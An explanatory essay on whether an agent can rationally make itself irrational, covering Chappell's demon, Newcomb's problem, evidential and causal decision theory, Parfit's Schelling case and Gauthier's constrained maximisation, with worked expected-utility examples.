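# Should an agent make itself irrational when rationality is punished?

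## Cases in which being rational is punished

An agent that reasons well can get less of what it wants than one that reasons badly. Most work in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, assumes that good reasoners do better on average, but counterexamples are easy to build. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Chappell imagines an evil demon who scans people's brains and tortures only those whose rational capacities exceed a minimal baseline. In a milder case, people earn a reward each time they honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. Chappell calls this "beneficial irrationality".

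Suppose a woman learns on Thursday that the demon will scan her on Friday, and she has a pill that will permanently ruin her reasoning. Whether she should take it raises three questions. The first is whether it is rational to take the pill on Thursday, while she can still think. The second is whether she is a rational agent on Friday, after the pill has taken effect. The third is whether her later acts can be rational because they result from a condition she had excellent reason to bring about. For example, on Saturday she might bet her savings on a lottery number that came to her in a dream.

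An earlier post by Chappell, *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), gives a reason to keep these questions separate, for instance whether the pill was a good idea and whether everything that follows from it is fine too. A tendency to act in some way can affect its owner through the consequences of the acts it produces, and also because other people may harm or reward the owner simply for having it. Chappell calls a tendency "desirable" if it has high expected value when both kinds of effect are counted, and "rationality-enhancing" if it has high expected value through the acts it produces. The tendency the woman gets from the pill is desirable, because the demon spares her, but it is almost as far from rationality-enhancing as possible.

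### The vocabulary

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates this for a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to passing after studying, −8 to failing after studying, 5 to passing without studying, and −2 to failing without studying. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

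A straightforward maximiser is an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility at the time of acting. If such an agent has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, then on Saturday they weigh the future effects of helping, such as the friend's gratitude, their own reputation and a sore back. The promise matters to them only through such effects, unless they value keeping promises for its own sake.

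A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, like a driver's tendency to brake when a ball rolls into the road. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to make a choice based on its beliefs and aims. Two agents can have the same disposition but different decision procedures. For example, two shoppers may both reliably buy the cheapest olive oil, so that their purchases look the same, even though one compares prices per litre and the other always takes a bottle from the bottom shelf, where the shop happens to keep the cheap ones.

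An agent self-modifies when it changes its own dispositions, preferences or decision procedure. It can do this by ordinary means as well as by something like the pill. For example, a man who oversleeps can drill himself for a month and acquire a disposition to get up at the alarm without deliberating.

An agent is transparent if others can read its dispositions with certainty, and translucent if they can read them better than chance but not perfectly. A small child hiding a biscuit behind its back is more or less transparent. A poker player whose hand trembles on some of his bluffs is translucent. Chappell's demon can read his victims with certainty, so pretending to be irrational doesn't help them. One reader objected that the victim really wants the other party to believe she is irrational, and that she has to be irrational only because Chappell made the other party effectively omniscient.

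Suppose the demon sometimes misjudges who is rational. He tortures a rational person with probability q and an irrational person, by mistake, with probability r. Let L be the utility the woman would lose by being tortured, and c the utility she would lose by reasoning badly for the rest of her life. Taking the pill has the higher expected utility when (q − r) × L is greater than c. If L is 100,000, q is 0.8 and r is 0.3, the pill reduces her expected loss from torture by 50,000, so taking it has the higher expected utility if c is less than 50,000. If the demon guesses at random, q equals r, so the pill doesn't reduce her risk of torture and she still loses c.

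### Newcomb's problem

Most of the literature developed from a different case, in which the agent's payoff depends on a forecast of its choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she is right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes are fixed by the time it chooses.

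| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. An agent who follows it weights each outcome by how likely that outcome is, given that the agent performs the act. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility, the sums for a 99% predictor are:

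- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So EDT recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. This recommendation doesn't depend on the predictor being nearly perfect. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general formulas. If the predictor errs with probability ε, one-boxing is worth (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. Both are worth $500,500 when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is more accurate than that. This makes the problem more realistic than it looks, since *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes in detail how a predictor could reach good, though not near-perfect, accuracy in scenarios that could occur in real life.

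Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Let p be the probability that the opaque box already contains the million. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box, so the agent uses the same p for both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is and however accurate the predictor is.

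The table gives the same result without probabilities. In each column, the lower row is $1,000 better than the upper one. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The textbook illustrates the argument with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. Because the agent knows this in advance, the agent can follow her advice without seeing the signal, or even without having such a friend.

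Dominance reasoning can fail when an act is connected to its outcome. A student with an exam might reason that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. Followers of EDT and CDT agree that she is wrong, but they disagree about which kind of connection between act and outcome invalidates the argument. Under EDT, it is enough that the act is evidence about the outcome, and in Newcomb's problem it is very strong evidence. Under CDT, the act has to influence the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between "auspicious" acts, which are signs of something good, and "efficacious" acts, which bring it about.

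Newcomb's problem may look bad for CDT, but other cases look bad for EDT. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook's figures, a woman gains 1 unit from smoking and loses 10 if she gets cancer, and she puts her chance of cancer at 80% given that she smokes and 20% given that she doesn't. Her expected value, conditional on each act, is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so under EDT she should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes, whereas under CDT she should smoke. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one.

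### What the penaliser responds to

Newcomb's predictor forecasts what an agent will choose, whereas Chappell's demon assesses whether the agent's mind is rational. This difference affects whether the agent has to change itself to escape the penalty. A causal decision theorist may still see the two cases as alike, since both leave a rational agent worse off than an irrational one. The predictor and the demon may even use the same method. In the textbook's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a demon who scans the agent's brain the night before.

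A penaliser is anyone or anything that makes an agent worse off for what the agent does, would do, or is. The smoker's gene makes some people worse off, but it isn't a penaliser because it doesn't do so in response to their choices or reasoning. A penaliser may respond to the act, the predicted act, the procedure that produces the act, or the agent's motive for acting that way or for having that procedure.

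Most everyday penalties are for acts, such as a fine for parking in a loading bay. A driver doesn't have to change his character to respond to such a fine. A straightforward maximiser counts it among the consequences of parking there and usually parks somewhere else. If he is late for a flight and the fine is small, he may park in the bay and pay. CDT and EDT agree in both cases, because parking there causes the fine.

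Newcomb's predictor responds to a predicted act, so whether the agent has any use for self-modification depends on the decision theory he started with. A follower of EDT takes one box without modifying himself and normally collects the million. A follower of CDT will take both, and the predictor will foresee this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he would gladly have accepted a binding commitment to one-box if someone had offered it before the prediction, because it would then have helped to cause the million to be there. Once the boxes are filled, the same commitment would only cost him $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal theorist can therefore hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box. The woman's three questions therefore come up here too, even though nobody is tortured or loses their wits.

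In other cases, followers of both CDT and EDT would gain by changing how they make decisions. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a man is dying in the desert when a driver offers him a lift if he will pay her $1,000 in town. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in town, paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good, so he would keep his money under either theory. Because he knows this, he can't honestly promise to pay, and she drives off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that he wouldn't need to change if he started out with a better decision procedure.

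Some apparent penalties for being sane also turn out to be penalties for a predicted act. In a case that Parfit named after the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber has no reason to threaten a man who is visibly out of his mind, because he expects the threats to fail. A sane man whom the robber expected to refuse just as stubbornly would be equally safe.

Penalties for acts and for predicted acts are both choice-based. Chappell's demon imposes a procedure-based penalty, which depends on how people reason, whatever they then choose. One can tell the two kinds apart by holding the choice fixed and varying the reasoning behind it. In Newcomb's problem, a man who predictably takes one box out of a superstition about clear plastic gets the million like any other one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the predictor "doesn't care how or why you one-box". They contrast her with an imaginary predictor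 who rewards only agents whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first option, and they reserve the word "fair" for problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's behaviour.

An agent cannot escape a procedure-based penalty by choosing differently. Even if the woman deliberately made idiotic choices all Friday, the demon would still find a brain well above his baseline. Her only remedy is to become a different sort of reasoner before the scan. How much she must give up depends on what the penaliser objects to. If a mind reader punishes only followers of CDT, she can easily escape by adopting another theory and still reason well. Chappell's demon is much harsher because he measures rational capacity itself, so no theory of choice will get her below his baseline as long as she is any good at applying it.

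Even an agent who really changes may still be penalized if the penalty depends on motives. Suppose an aunt plans to leave her house to a nephew who visits her out of affection, and she is a shrewd judge of motives. One nephew visits as often as his brother and will reliably keep visiting, but he does it to get the house, so he would get nothing. He therefore tries to become fond of her, and after a year or two he really is. This solves his problem if the aunt considers only why he visits now, but not if she also considers why he became fond of her, since he did that to get the house.

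Chappell's demon could adopt the aunt's stricter policy and torture both those who reason well and those who stopped reasoning well in order to escape him. The pill would then not protect the woman, even though it would still make her irrational. The demon would spare somebody who lost the ability to reason well in a car accident, but he would still torture the woman if she staged an accident to escape him.

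## The view that one can rationally make oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) defends a view on which the woman has an excellent reason to take the pill on Thursday, but acts irrationally when she bets her savings on a dream on Saturday. He develops it for the self-interest theory, on which each person's one ultimate aim is that their own life go as well as possible for them. Someone who applies this theory to every act is a straightforward maximiser whose utilities measure their own welfare.

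Unless a person values being rational for its own sake, rationality is only a means to this aim. A means can still be important, and Parfit compares rationality to clinging to a rock to escape death. But people sometimes do better without a means that usually serves them well, and he describes a case in which a man would do much better if he were irrational.

### Schelling's Case

A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police. The nearest town is far away, so the police will need at least fifteen minutes. The robber orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold. Unless the robber gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one.

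As long as the father thinks clearly, he has two terrible options. If he opens the safe, the robber will have the gold and a motive to kill the whole family, since any of them could tell the police the make and number of his car. If the father refuses, the robber will probably shoot one child to show that he is serious about killing the others. The father thinks it very likely that they will all die either way.

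The father also has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and he swallows a mouthful before the robber can stop him. Within seconds he is reeling around the room and telling the robber to go ahead and kill the children, because he loves them. The robber tries torture. The father cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats and torture work by giving a person a reason to comply, and the father no longer responds to reasons in the usual way. The robber can't get the safe open, so he can only flee before the police arrive. He also has less reason to kill the father, who is now unlikely to write down the robber's number plate. The father may hurt himself or the children in the meantime, but he has no gun, so this risk is much smaller than the one he has reduced.

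The idea comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), a study of threats and bargaining. Schelling argued that it can be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational", especially when one can't hide how rational one is. He saw drugging one's brain as one of several defences against extortion. A person might do equally well by moving somewhere remote, getting their assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand they use to sign cheques.

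Parfit holds that it is rational for the father to drink the drug on any plausible theory of rationality, but that what he does afterwards is still very irrational. Many people are attracted to the principle that someone can't be irrational in acting on a motive if it was rational for him to give himself that motive and would be irrational for him to get rid of it. Parfit uses the case against this principle. While the robber is in the house, the father's drugged motives meet both conditions, yet he gives his love for his children as a reason for the robber to kill them. Parfit concludes that the principle is false and calls the case one of "rational irrationality".

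This position is hard to reject because both of its verdicts rest on the same standard, which is how well an act serves the father's aims. Drinking the drug is rational because it serves them better than anything else he could do at that moment, and most of what he does under its influence is irrational because it serves them badly. Someone who rejects this combination must either say that the father should have kept his wits and left his children in greater danger, or find a way to call his later behaviour rational.

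The philosopher David Gauthier took the latter course. His general theory is that acts are rational if they come from a useful disposition, but he also raised a simpler objection to this example. The father's wild behaviour persuades the robber that threats are useless. It therefore benefits the father, and acts that benefit him are rational on the self-interest theory too.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit replied by changing one detail. Now the robber sees the father take the drug and already knows that it causes temporary madness, so the father no longer has to do anything to convince him. Before the robber leaves, the father beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts have no effect on the robber, so they do only harm.

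The amendment answers Gauthier's objection by separating the benefit of being mad from the effects of doing mad things. The objection is also weaker than it looks in the original case. The father's ravings do help, but he isn't raving in order to persuade anyone. He is lucky rather than rational, like a man who runs out of his kitchen to escape an imaginary tiger just before the gas explodes.

Gauthier also argued, in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, that someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that in cases like this one the policy doesn't require the actions. The father's plan depends on his being in a certain state, and the beatings and the burnt manuscripts are unwelcome side-effects of that state. Similarly, a patient who takes a medicine knowing that it will make her vomit can accept the vomiting without thinking that it does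 her any good.

### When the change pays

Whether an agent should make itself irrational depends on the expected utility of the change compared with that of the alternatives. With the fallible demon, the woman had to compare (q − r) × L, the expected loss from torture that the pill prevents, with c, the cost of reasoning badly afterwards. That cost depends on how many decisions she still has to make. If she faces n decisions and makes each of them worse by d on average, the change pays when

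(q − r) × L > n × d.

Suppose the change cuts her chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.1, the penalty is 100, and the change makes each later decision worse by 2. It then reduces her expected penalty by 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it is worth making if fewer than 40 such decisions follow. If she makes ten decisions a day that are important enough to count, the losses from a permanent pill cancel its benefit after four days. With a penalty of 100,000, the limit rises to 40,000 decisions, or about eleven years.

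A temporary change limits n. If the pill wears off after one day, she makes ten worse decisions and loses 20, which leaves a net gain of 60 however long she lives afterwards. The father's drug is better still, because it has to last only until the police arrive. Parfit agrees that the duration matters. If the father had to choose his state of mind for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold.

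A temporary change helps only if the agent knows when the penaliser will look. The woman knows that the demon is coming on Friday. If he came without warning, she would have to be irrational all the time and would lose 20 a day. Since each scan she prepares for saves her 80, permanent irrationality would leave her better off only if the scans came, on average, more often than once every four days.

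She also has to consider the chance that the pill won't wear off. Suppose she has 1,000 decisions ahead of her, so that she would lose 2,000 instead of 20 if the damage were permanent. If the chance of permanent damage is s, her expected loss from bad decisions is 20 + 1,980 × s, which is less than 80 only if s is below about 3%. A drug that wears off by itself is safer than one that requires an antidote, because a person who can no longer reason well may decide not to take it.

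The figure of 2 per decision is an average, which can mislead here because someone who reasons badly may make ninety-nine harmless choices and then one that ruins her. This is why it matters that the father has no gun. If he had one within reach, a few minutes of madness could do him as much harm as the robbery.

### Why pretending would be better

An agent who only pretends to be irrational keeps the ability to make good decisions. With the same figures, and a 20% chance that the demon sees through the act, the woman's options compare as follows:

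| Option | Expected loss from the penalty | Loss from worse decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Take a pill that lasts one day | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Take a pill that lasts ten days | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Pretend | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Pretending is the best option here even though it fails twice as often as the pill. If we ignore the effort of keeping up the act, pretending is better than the one-day pill as long as it fails less than 30% of the time.

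Parfit accepts that the father would do better if he merely appeared insane, but supposes that this is impossible. The drug might give people a characteristic look in the eyes, for example, or the robber might be convinced only if he sees the father drink it. Pretending to take the drug wouldn't save the children, because the robber would know that the father was faking.

The same issue comes up with promises. A straightforward maximiser breaks a promise whenever doing so benefits him, so people who recognise him as one won't make agreements with him. He could solve this by becoming trustworthy, but Parfit points out that he might do even better by appearing trustworthy and breaking some promises in secret. Parfit sets this possibility aside by assuming that everyone is transparent. He adds that many people in fact can't lie convincingly, and that cheap and accurate lie detectors could make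 this true of more of them. The assumption matters because if pretending worked, nobody would have to become irrational, and there would be no irrational acts to argue about.

How often people can carry off such a pretence is an empirical question, but Schelling gives some reasons why it may be hard. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. If someone knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A truth is generally easier to prove than a falsehood, so Schelling advises anyone who wants others to believe something to "make it true".

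In his main example of this, a buyer changes his own incentives without reasoning any worse. The buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, so he has good reason to refuse. If the seller can see that the bet is binding, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

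In Schelling's Case, a time-locked safe that nobody could open before morning would have made the robber's threats pointless. Even a strong sedative might have done so, since an unconscious man can't open a safe or beat his children. So the case doesn't show that people who face threats generally need to become irrational. The father needs to be unable to give the robber what he wants, and madness is one way to achieve this. The case supports Parfit's conclusion only because the drug is the father's best available option, but Parfit needs only one such case.

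The commenter on Chappell's post who objected that the victim only needs others to believe she is irrational extended the point using game theory. The victim really wants the other player to believe that she will follow a particular strategy. If he believes it, he will adjust his own strategy, and hers may then be the best reply to his. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The commenter concludes that behaviour that would have been irrational is no longer so once the other player expects it.

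This works quite well for the father's refusal to open the safe. If the robber is sure that the father will never open it, he leaves, and the refusal does no harm. But it doesn't work for burning the manuscripts, because the robber's beliefs don't make that a good response.

The commenter also doesn't explain how a sane father could get the robber to believe him. Later in the thread, the commenter mentions a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires each choice in a plan to still seem rational when the time comes to make it. A sane father's plan to refuse whatever happens would probably fail this condition. He might well give in once the shooting started, and the robber can work this out. The drug solves the problem by removing the father's ability to reconsider.

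Another reader replied to the commenter that the demon's penalty doesn't depend on any choice. The commenter is right that the woman only needs the demon to believe she is irrational, even if the belief is false. But if the demon makes no mistakes, she can produce that belief only by becoming irrational. The objection therefore leaves fewer situations in which real irrationality is useful, but doesn't change Parfit's verdict on those that remain.

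### Irrational acts that nobody can avoid

On Parfit's view, the father can't avoid acting irrationally during the robbery, whether or not he takes the drug. Not taking it would be irrational because he would be giving up his best chance of saving his family, and taking it will make him act irrationally until it wears off.

Parfit thinks that many people, perhaps most, are in a milder version of the father's position. His example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. Because of this desire, she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. Kate believes that only happiness makes her life go well, so she judges that working this hard is worse for her. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

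Suppose Kate's strong desire brings her 50 units of happiness a year but takes away 10 through exhaustion, while a weaker desire would bring her 20 without exhausting her. She does better with the strong desire, by 40 to 20. She would do better still if she kept the strong desire and went to bed on the nights when she is overworking. Nobody forces her to stay up, and staying up is irrational on the self-interest theory. Kate answers that she would reliably go to bed only if she cared less about the books. She stays up because of a desire that is good for her, so she can say that she acts irrationally without being irrational.

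This answer assumes that people's acts always follow from their desires and dispositions. If that is wrong, Kate could sometimes go to bed by an effort of will. Parfit would then have her say that she is irrational only in a very weak sense, because it would be very hard for her to stop working and irrational for her to change her desires to make it easier.

The argument also applies beyond Kate's case. Acquiring a disposition is an act, so the self-interest theory applies to it as it does to any other act. Parfit considers someone who can acquire a useful disposition that will sometimes lead them to act against their own interests. Under the theory, it would be irrational not to acquire the disposition, but if they do acquire it, they will act irrationally on some later occasion. They therefore cannot always act rationally by the theory's standard.

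This seems to conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which people can't be obliged to do what is impossible for them. If Kate can't always act rationally, it seems unfair to criticise her for failing to. Parfit replies that the principle concerns a particular kind of impossibility. Kate could have gone to bed in the sense that nothing stopped her except her own desires. If her desires counted as an excuse, people who think that desires determine all our acts would have to conclude that nobody ever does anything wrong or irrational.

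The reply is more convincing for Kate than for the father. A drug can damage a person's abilities as well as change what he wants, and we don't call a sleepwalker irrational for walking into a wardrobe. But the father, at least as Parfit describes him, isn't like a sleepwalker. He still has beliefs and desires and draws conclusions from them, but he draws the wrong ones, such as that he should burn his manuscripts because he wants to keep them.

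Parfit also argues that unavoidable irrationality can't count against the self-interest theory in particular, because any plausible theory would have the same implication in Schelling's Case. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already agrees that the father's drugged acts are irrational. Gauthier, who thinks they are rational, can deny that the father cannot avoid acting irrationally.

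The self-interest theory still gives useful advice, which is a better reason not to see a defect here. The father can compare his options by their expected effects, and drinking the drug is by far the best. Kate can make the same comparison and keep her strong desire. The theory would have a serious problem if it condemned everything the father could do and left him with no way to choose. Parfit concludes that people who can't always act rationally should do the best they can, which in these cases means acquiring the useful disposition and putting up with some irrational acts. The same reasoning leads him to accept that a theory of rationality might be self-effacing.

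### Does "rational irrationality" make sense?

The idea that one can rationally make oneself irrational sounds like a contradiction. David Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) discusses how to avoid one, although it concerns people with limited time and attention rather than victims of robbers. Suppose a woman needs a hotel room for a conference and decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This method seems rational, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and to book a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. That booking doesn't seem rational, and she would probably change it if someone pointed this out.

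The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox, writing in 1921 that where deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad thinks a good account should instead explain why it can't be rational to act irrationally, even when the act results from rational deliberation, and why people are tempted to think otherwise. It should also explain how psychologists can call mental shortcuts perfectly reasonable while showing that they lead to errors.

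Many theorists try to remove the paradox by judging an act's rationality by the deliberation behind it. They follow Herbert Simon, who called behaviour procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation. On this approach, the hotel booking is rational because the deliberation that led to it was rational.

Thorstad objects that this forces people to give the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that they may be managing their thinking rationally. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy will allow some mistakes. But the quick reasoning was still poor and the answer is still wrong, and we can't account for this if we judge the answer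 by the merits of the policy.

His own solution is to judge each level separately by the same maximising standard. On one version, a booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a method of booking is rational if no other method does. The two verdicts can differ because the effort of thinking lowers the method's expected utility but not the booking's.

Parfit's treatment of Schelling's Case has the same structure. He calls drinking the drug rational and the father's later acts irrational. The verdicts differ because the robber responds to the father's state of mind, so being irrational benefits the father in a way that burning his manuscripts does not. Since no single act is both rational and irrational, the account meets Thorstad's demand, although "rationally caused irrationality" would be a clearer name for it. Thorstad suggests that people mistakenly call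 an act rational because they want to emphasise how well the person deliberated. Someone who admires the father's quick thinking could make the same mistake about burning the manuscripts.

The phrase is more problematic when it describes a person. Parfit writes that people like Kate can regard the irrationality of their acts with "complacency", even if they partly regret the consequences. Thorstad is less forgiving about a similar case, in which a mother is so busy working out how to pay for food, school and electricity that she borrows too much and her family loses its home. He thinks she allocated her attention rationally, but her family can still blame her for taking the loan.

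Calling Kate's late nights irrational has a practical use even if she can be complacent about them. If she found one evening that she could go to bed without caring any less about her books, she would have good reason to do so. And if the father had a lucid minute that the robber couldn't detect, he should use it to put out the fire and save what is left of his manuscripts.

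## The view that acts from a useful disposition are rational

David Gauthier agrees with Parfit that rationality should serve an agent's aims, but he applies this standard to dispositions instead of single acts. On his view, a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. An agent who acquires a useful disposition and later acts on it hasn't become irrational, even if the act makes her worse off.

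Gauthier set out this view most fully in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to show that it is rational to keep mutually beneficial agreements even when the agent would gain by breaking them. Darwall stresses that Gauthier thinks his theory is correct, and not just that people would do well to believe it. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls such theories "non-classical", because they keep the idea of maximising expected value but drop the requirement to maximise it at the moment of acting.

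The view applies to choices, not beliefs. Gauthier accepts that reasoning badly about what is true could benefit a person without becoming good reasoning. So the woman who took the pill would still have no good reason to trust her dream about the lottery, but betting on it could be rational if the bet came from the best disposition she could have had.

### Why an assurance needs a reason behind it

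In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues for the view with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The neighbour will help first if she expects the farmer to return the favour, but he is about to sell up and retire to Florida. He has no reputation to protect and is indifferent to her.

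Suppose that receiving help is worth 10 and giving it means a loss of 4. The farmer gains 0 if he harvests alone, 6 if he and his neighbour help each other, and 10 if she helps him and he doesn't help her. Once his own crops are in, helping her would only lose him 4, so a straightforward maximiser would refuse. Because she knows this, she stays at home and he gains 0.

The farmer could get her help by sincerely assuring her that he will return it. An insincere assurance won't work, because he is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity. But to be sincere, he has to intend to help her and believe that he will. If he knows that he will have sufficient reason not to help, and that he acts on his reasons, he can't believe that he will help. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has to regard helping her as what he will have most reason to do when the time comes.

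One could object that the farmer needs this attitude only while he is talking to his neighbour. Perhaps the reasons for helping weigh more when he gives the assurance, and the reasons against weigh more once his barn is full. Gauthier replies that the farmer can foresee this shift. If he knows today that the reasons against helping will outweigh the others in two weeks, he can't sincerely tell her that he will help.

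Another objection is that 0 is the best a rational farmer can do. A worse reasoner might get 6, just as a better liar might get 10. Gauthier answers that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that being a poor liar does. The farmer is physically and mentally able to help, and would do so if he thought he had sufficient reason. His view of what counts as a reason keeps him from getting the 6, and Gauthier thinks he should change that view.

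His alternative is to assess whole courses of action. Giving a sincere assurance and then honouring it is worth 6, which is the best course the farmer can choose. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be worth 10, and this could happen, since sincere people sometimes change their minds. But the farmer can't plan to do this, because an assurance he planned to break would be insincere.

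### What a constrained maximiser does

The farmers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gauthier recommends that people facing such games become constrained maximisers, who cooperate with those they think share this disposition and otherwise act in their own interest.

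Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that such a person first works out which combination of actions the players would agree on if they could bargain rationally and bind themselves to the result. She then does her part, provided she is confident enough that the others will do theirs. The agreement can be imaginary, so the players don't need to have met. If she expects the other player to defect, she defects too.

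Some game theorists think it is inconsistent to say that rational players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if the payoffs already express everything a player prefers, a player who cooperates either has misunderstood the game or is playing a different one. Sugden thinks this argument settles the question by definition. He takes the payoffs to describe what each player would prefer if there were no other players to consider, which leaves open what it is rational to do in a game.

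Transparent agents do better as constrained maximisers, because others can see their disposition and will cooperate only with agents who will reciprocate. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, and there is a 60% chance that the other player is willing to cooperate. A constrained maximiser can expect 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.53, while a straightforward maximiser can expect only 1/3, because the other player will always defect against it. The straightforward maximiser could expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.73 only if willing cooperators failed to recognise its disposition.

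This calculation is wrong because it treats the other player's behaviour as independent of one's own disposition. If dispositions are visible, nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, who gets 1/3, while the constrained maximiser still gets 0.53. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier's discussion as a competition between these two arguments, of which Gauthier accepts the second. A follower of CDT can accept it too, since a visible disposition influences how other people act. The dispute with Parfit is only about the acts that follow.

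### How well people must read each other

Real people are translucent at best, so Gauthier also works out how good they have to be at recognising each other. Let u′ be the utility of mutual defection and u″ the utility of mutual cooperation, where 0 < u′ < u″ < 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, p is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate; otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, q is the chance that she cooperates by mistake and he exploits her.

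Everyone gets at least u′ unless someone exploits them, so it helps to start there and add the gains and losses. A constrained maximiser meets another with chance r, and with chance p they then gain u″ − u′ each. She meets a straightforward maximiser with chance 1 − r, and with chance q she then loses u′. Her expected utility is

u′ + r × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − r) × q × u′.

A straightforward maximiser gains only when he meets a constrained one and exploits her, which brings him 1 − u′ more than mutual defection. His expected utility is

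u′ + r × q × (1 − u′).

The constrained maximiser does better if her gains from cooperation exceed her losses to exploiters plus what she could have gained by exploiting others. Dividing by r × q × (u″ − u′) gives the condition in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement*:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. It is always greater than 1, so the disposition is never advantageous if people can only guess at each other's dispositions and p equals q. The second term is the loss from meeting exploiters, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

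With u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, both kinds of agent can expect exactly 0.4. If q falls to 0.1, the constrained maximiser can expect about 0.42 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.37.

The threshold depends heavily on the company one keeps. With the same payoffs, it changes as follows:

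| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | If p = 0.6, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.28 |

A constrained maximiser must be an excellent judge of character to do well among people who mostly cheat, but she can make many more mistakes and still do well among people like herself.

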